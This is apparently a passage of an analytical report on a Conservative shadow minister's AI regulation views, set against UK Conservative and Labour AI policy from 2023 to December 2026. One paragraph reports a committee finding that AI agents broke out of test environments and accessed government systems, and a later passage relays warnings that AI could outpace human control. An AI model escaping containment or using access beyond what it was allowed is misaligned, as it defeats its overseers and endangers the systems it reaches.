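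On 13 January 2025 Mak asked Kyle why he had not stood up to the Chancellor over the cut. Kyle said that the exascale project "never existed, because the money never existed", and accused the Conservatives of a fraud on the scientific community. Mak included both losses in a list of eight "acts of harm" by Labour, which he also published on his website. On 14 May Mak said twice that the Conservatives had fully funded the supercomputer. Kyle replied that his department had not received "a single letter" from the Treasury committing the money.

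An official answer from September 2024 supports Kyle. Asked about the costs and benefits of the Edinburgh machine, Clark wrote that the Conservatives had announced it in the March 2023 Budget, "but no new funding was allocated for it", as Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2024) records. Clark was not neutral, because she belonged to the government that had cancelled the project. Her answer does not rule out that Conservative ministers meant to pay for the machine from the department's existing budget, nor does it cover the AI Research Resource.

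Computer Weekly's *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with £750m funding pledge* notes that Conservatives repeatedly disputed Labour's account. But Mak could have proved his claim with a Treasury letter or a line in the department's budget, and he produced neither in the Commons. Kyle said nobody had been able to show him a departmental document confirming the funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle*. Unless such a document appears, the more likely explanation is that the Conservatives promised the machine without setting money aside for it. Mak was therefore probably wrong to say "fully funded", although Edinburgh's £31 million shows the university had taken the promise seriously.

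Mak had a stronger case on the merits of the project. Within weeks of the May exchange, Labour committed £750 million to a national supercomputer in Edinburgh, nearly as much as in the original plan. In the UK government's *Scotland to host UK's national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*, ministers also promised to expand the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030. They told Mak in July that this expansion was part of £2 billion for AI up to 2029–30.

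In March 2026, Kendall spoke of £1 billion for publicly owned supercomputers that academics and small companies could use free for AI work. In June, a new AI Hardware Plan included £750 million for a national AI supercomputer, according to Astro Awani's *UK peruntuk AS$1 bilion bangunkan superkomputer nasional dengan AI* (2026). These sums may overlap, so adding them could overstate the total.

Builders had completed the frame of the Edinburgh supercomputer's building by September 2026, according to *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026), published by EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre. EPCC was still choosing a supplier that autumn and expected the service to begin in the first quarter of 2028, according to its newsletter, EPCC (2026).

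Public spending on this scale is compatible with light-touch regulation, because building a supercomputer places no duties on the companies that use it. Mak had been asking for state investment in technology since 2016.

### Safety institutions and frontier AI

In the February 2025 debate, Mak also said that the Conservatives had "led the way on developing safe AI" by holding the first AI safety summit in 2023 and creating the AI Safety Institute to address the risks of advanced AI. He criticised Keir Starmer for missing a later summit in the series. He made both remarks while listing Conservative achievements and Labour failures, and he did not discuss what the institute had found or which dangers worried him.

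An institute that tests models but does not regulate fits Mak's general approach, but it is not known whether he thought it was enough. He said nothing about binding rules for frontier AI in his Commons exchanges as shadow technology secretary between November 2024 and June 2025, or in the last 20 of his 41 written questions, which run to July 2025. He neither repeated nor rejected Conservative ministers' 2024 view that every country would eventually need to legislate.

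When Mak did ask about regulation, he usually asked about its costs or how it could help business. In March 2025 he asked whether ministers would talk to technology companies about the cost of complying with data protection rules. In July he asked how regulators had "enabled AI innovation in their sectors". Ministers replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use, which is close to the position in the Conservatives' white paper. The word "most" left room for separate rules on the most powerful models, but he did not ask what those rules might be.

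## How his position compares with other Conservatives and with Labour

Mak never said whether the companies building the most powerful models needed rules of their own. Conservative ministers had answered that question in February 2024, nine months before he took the job. Labour promised a law for these companies in 2024 but rejected one in December 2026.

| Question | Mak, 2024–25 | Sunak's government, 2023–24 | Labour, 2024–25 | Labour, December 2026 |
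|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are existing regulators enough? | Praised the system Labour inherited, without detail | Yes for most uses, with central co-ordination | Yes for most AI | Yes for most AI, with new powers over chatbots |
| Do frontier developers need binding duties? | No stated view | Eventually, with no date | Yes, in a British law | Not in a British law alone |
| How close should Britain stay to EU rules? | Stay out of them | Separate system, with officials tracking how it fits with foreign rules | Separate system, with some overlap on the most powerful models | Separate system, with global standards agreed through the G20 |
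| What would justify new law? | A "last resort", undefined | Failure of existing powers and voluntary measures, and a targeted remedy | Voluntary promises need legal backing | A specific harm that existing law misses |

### The Conservative leadership

Rishi Sunak acknowledged that AI might threaten human existence, and Michelle Donelan and his other ministers expected frontier developers to face binding duties one day. But the party's 2024 manifesto proposed no new general AI law, although it did promise to ban sexualised deepfakes, according to Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?* Mak's silence on frontier models was therefore closer to the manifesto than to the policy paper his colleagues had published four months earlier.

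Julia Lopez succeeded Mak in July 2025. A year later, Labour broke up the department they had both shadowed (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). The AI minister now works from the Cabinet Office, and science has moved to an enlarged business department.

Speaking about AI rules at a conference in Westminster in July 2026, Kemi Badenoch compared AI to the internet in the early to mid-1990s. Koopman reported her as saying, "The cat's out of the bag. We can't control it." She wanted Britain to specialise in developing AI, which meant keeping AI companies in the country.

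Badenoch's warning that over-regulation would keep companies away repeats Mak's economic argument, but "We can't control it" goes further than anything he said. Regulation can only be a last resort if it works when everything else has failed, and her remark, taken literally, implies that it would not. She may only have meant that Britain cannot stop the technology from spreading, which is compatible with rules on how British companies use it. She was also speaking before the events of that autumn, so her remarks are a poor guide to how her party would respond to them.

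### Conservatives who want more law

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced an AI regulation bill in the House of Lords in 2023. It lapsed before the 2024 election, and he introduced a second version afterwards. The bill would keep most of the Sunak government's system but give it a legal basis by writing the white paper's five principles into law. It would also create a permanent AI Authority to co-ordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them.

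Holmes told a London audience in May 2025, when Mak was still in post, that having to choose between innovation and regulation was "complete nonsense". He said "right-size" regulation would be good for innovators and investors as well as for citizens (Hogg, 2025, *'Complete nonsense' to choose between AI innovation and regulation*). This challenges Mak's tendency to count the costs of rules without considering whether they also help companies, for example by making customers more willing to trust a product. Mak could reply that everyone favours the right amount of regulation and that the dispute is over how much that is. Holmes has at least set out his answer in a bill that Parliament can examine, although bills from individual peers rarely become law without the government's support.

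In *MP considers policy challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, a column for his local newspaper, the former culture secretary Sir Jeremy Wright (2026) wrote that generative AI "could be dangerous in itself, not just in the wrong hands". This view raises a deeper problem for the sector-led approach, because the white paper assumed that danger depends on use. If Wright is right, a model could do some harm before any hospital or employer adopts it, when no sector regulator is responsible for it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described harm of this kind in November 2026, when it reported that AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems.

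Wright recommends listening to optimists as well as to those who fear the worst, and he describes regulation as a series of judgements about safety, copyright and the balance of power between the state and developers. But he draws a parallel with social media. He published the Online Harms White Paper in April 2019, and the Online Safety Act did not become law until October 2023. That delay is a reason not to wait, because a government that treats law as a last resort may need another four years once it decides to legislate, and AI models change far more in four years than social networks did.

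Lord Murray of Blidworth, another Conservative peer, was concerned with what happens after AI causes harm. At the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026, he asked Labour's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether the courts and regulators could cope if that harm were on a massive scale. Narayan admitted he worried about offenders automating faster than the authorities, and pointed to a new fund to help regulators build AI expertise.

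A few Conservatives now support an outright ban on the most advanced systems. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems", meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. More than 70 MPs and peers from several parties, including the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith, signed a letter supporting it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government opposed the bill. The Liberal Democrat leader, Sir Ed Davey, called for a treaty to pause superintelligent AI and for an international agency like the one for nuclear energy (Alencar, 2026, *Ed Davey calls for AI 'pause' as Burnham inks US-UK tech deal*).

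### Labour and the "EU-style model"

Mak accused Labour ministers of proposing an "EU-style model". The best evidence for this comes from Peter Kyle, who told London Tech Week in June 2024, three weeks before the election, that Labour would require frontier AI companies to release their safety data and would put the AI Safety Institute's existence and role into law. According to Davies, in *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety*, Kyle wanted to make sure that companies kept to the voluntary code they had already accepted and that new companies had to meet the same standards, but he did not want to disrupt the code.

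Mishcon de Reya's *Key AI commitments of the major UK political parties* (2024) identifies regulation of the most powerful AI models as the key AI commitment in Labour's manifesto. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, the new Labour government said it would seek legislation covering the developers of those models.

The EU AI Act also covers those models, so the two approaches overlapped. But Kyle's plan left out most of what Mak disliked about the EU's system. Kyle did not propose a list of high-risk uses, and his plan would have put no new duties on a small British company selling hiring software. The plan was at least as close to the binding requirements that Conservative ministers had outlined in February 2024 as it was to the EU's system, so if it was "EU-style", the Conservative proposal was too.

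Mak had some reason to be suspicious in late 2024, because Labour had not published a bill and nobody could be sure how broad it would be. He got a clear answer on 9 July 2025, when ministers replied to his question about regulators in a response published by Beyond the Vote. They left most AI to existing regulators "at the point of use", and said departments would give those regulators strategic direction and help them get the skills they needed.

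This was essentially the white paper's approach without the five principles. Ministers also wrote that they had already set out this view in the AI Opportunities Action Plan, so Mak had access to the evidence against his charge when he responded to the plan that January.

Mak had better grounds for concern about EU influence in other fields. In May 2025, after Keir Starmer's government agreed a new partnership with the EU, he asked whether joint research would require Britain to follow EU rules on gene editing and the precautionary principle, which he had attacked since 2016. Ministers did not answer directly, but said that a planned agreement on food and farm products would make trade cheaper and that Britain had been clear about the importance of new technologies. His question concerned farming and research, and is not evidence that Labour wanted the EU's rules on AI.

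Labour signed a European agreement on AI with the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and to which Britain still belongs. In February 2026, Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, asked Narayan why Britain had not yet ratified the agreement. Narayan said that it largely required countries to apply their existing human rights law to AI. Ministers had not decided whether to extend its obligations to all private companies, and he said they were adapting it to a British system that was "primarily sector-led rather than sweeping across the economy".

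Mak's fourth premise, that Labour was moving towards the EU model, is therefore mostly wrong. It was partly true of Labour's 2024 plans for a few frontier developers, but those plans never became a bill.

### How Labour gave up its AI bill

Labour abandoned its promise about the safety institute first. In February 2026 Narayan told the Joint Committee that he had "seen no reason" to change the institute's design, because no comparable body had such good access to models before their release. He promised to keep the question under review.

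The bill on frontier developers took longer to disappear. In May 2026 a Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked in the Commons, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" Narayan answered, according to the record published by Westminster Brief, that ministers had delivered 75 per cent of the AI Opportunities Action Plan. In the same exchange, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that the institute's tests had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan replied that many of those images were already illegal and that policy discussions were continuing.

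Labour was legislating on one harm at a time. Ministers had found that the Online Safety Act did not cover some chatbots, so they took powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring those chatbots under the earlier Act's rules on illegal content. They also made it a specific crime to create AI models capable of producing child sexual abuse material. This approach is close to Mak's "last resort" in practice, since ministers started with existing law and added to it where they found a gap.

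This method has a weakness, because it depends on someone looking for the gaps. Dame Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked Narayan whether anyone had completed the analysis of gaps in AI regulation that a Commons committee had requested in 2023. He had not seen one covering AI as a whole, and he could not say whether regulators outside his department had checked their own fields. Without such a check, ministers will usually discover a gap only after someone has been hurt. Mak's version has the same weakness, because he never said who should decide that existing law had failed.

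### The autumn of 2026

Narayan had defended the institute's voluntary arrangements by pointing to its unmatched access to new models. Koopman (2026) reports in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let the institute test its latest model before release. MPs summoned Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to discuss whether such testing should be compulsory.

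Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister that summer, told the United Nations in September that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. Hours earlier, President Donald Trump had rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control the technology.

Narayan's own statements that autumn varied in how open he seemed to new regulation. In a letter to the business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, on 23 September, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At Labour's conference he sought a middle way between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). He also said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because Britain had in effect already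 banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model.

John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was "overstating the position". He explained in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) that a developer who trains a model on unlicensed work may face a civil claim from the work's owners but has probably not committed a crime. A bigger problem with Narayan's argument is that even if nobody can build such a system in Britain, people there can still use one built abroad or be attacked by one.

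Narayan sounded more willing to legislate in his speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). He said, "We will legislate wherever necessary," but added that the government would not "look to law alone". He recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little until it created inspectors in 1833. The example supports spending on expert institutions, as he intended, but it is less helpful to his case against a bill, because those inspectors had a law to enforce.

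On 18 November, the business committee listed ten gaps in Britain's protection against dangerous AI. These included having no statutory right of access to models, no compulsory reporting of incidents and no power to stop a dangerous system. Two of the committee's eleven members were Conservatives.

On 30 November Burnham told senior MPs that AI might soon reach a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. He read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He gave Sunak credit for founding the institute.

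Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact":

- People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers should tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, perhaps by working inside their laboratories.
- AI should serve good purposes such as medicine, and developers should keep it away from people who would misuse it.

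He also created a cabinet committee on AI, and the government put another £500 million into work that included testing frontier models and defending against cyberattacks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A cyber security bill will require essential services and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours. None of these measures puts a duty on the companies developing frontier models. Burnham hopes to settle the compact at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

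Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out the kind of law that Kyle had promised. He told the BBC that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also opposed compulsory independent testing before release, although the head of MI6 had just called for such testing to become normal. He mainly feared that Britain might regulate and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Officials also worried that the AI Security Institute might lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. Reynolds said that Britain relied on sector-based oversight (EconoTimes, 2026, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*).

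Reynolds and Mak both feared that rules would drive companies away, but Mak worried about losing start-ups and investment, whereas Reynolds worried about losing access to models made abroad. That risk is serious for a country that depends on American developers, and the institute needs early access to find dangers in time. Yet Anthropic had already withheld a model under the voluntary system, so avoiding regulation does not guarantee access. Byrne argued that Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain, which would work if the British market is valuable enough for developers to accept them. The EU offers a partial test because its duties on general-purpose models already apply. If Reynolds is right, developers should be holding back their best models there.

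Burnham's plan may also reopen the question of a British law. He compared it to the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed common principles through the G20 and then applied them at home. If the Manchester Compact follows that pattern, ministers will have to decide whether developers can keep complying voluntarily or Parliament must require it.
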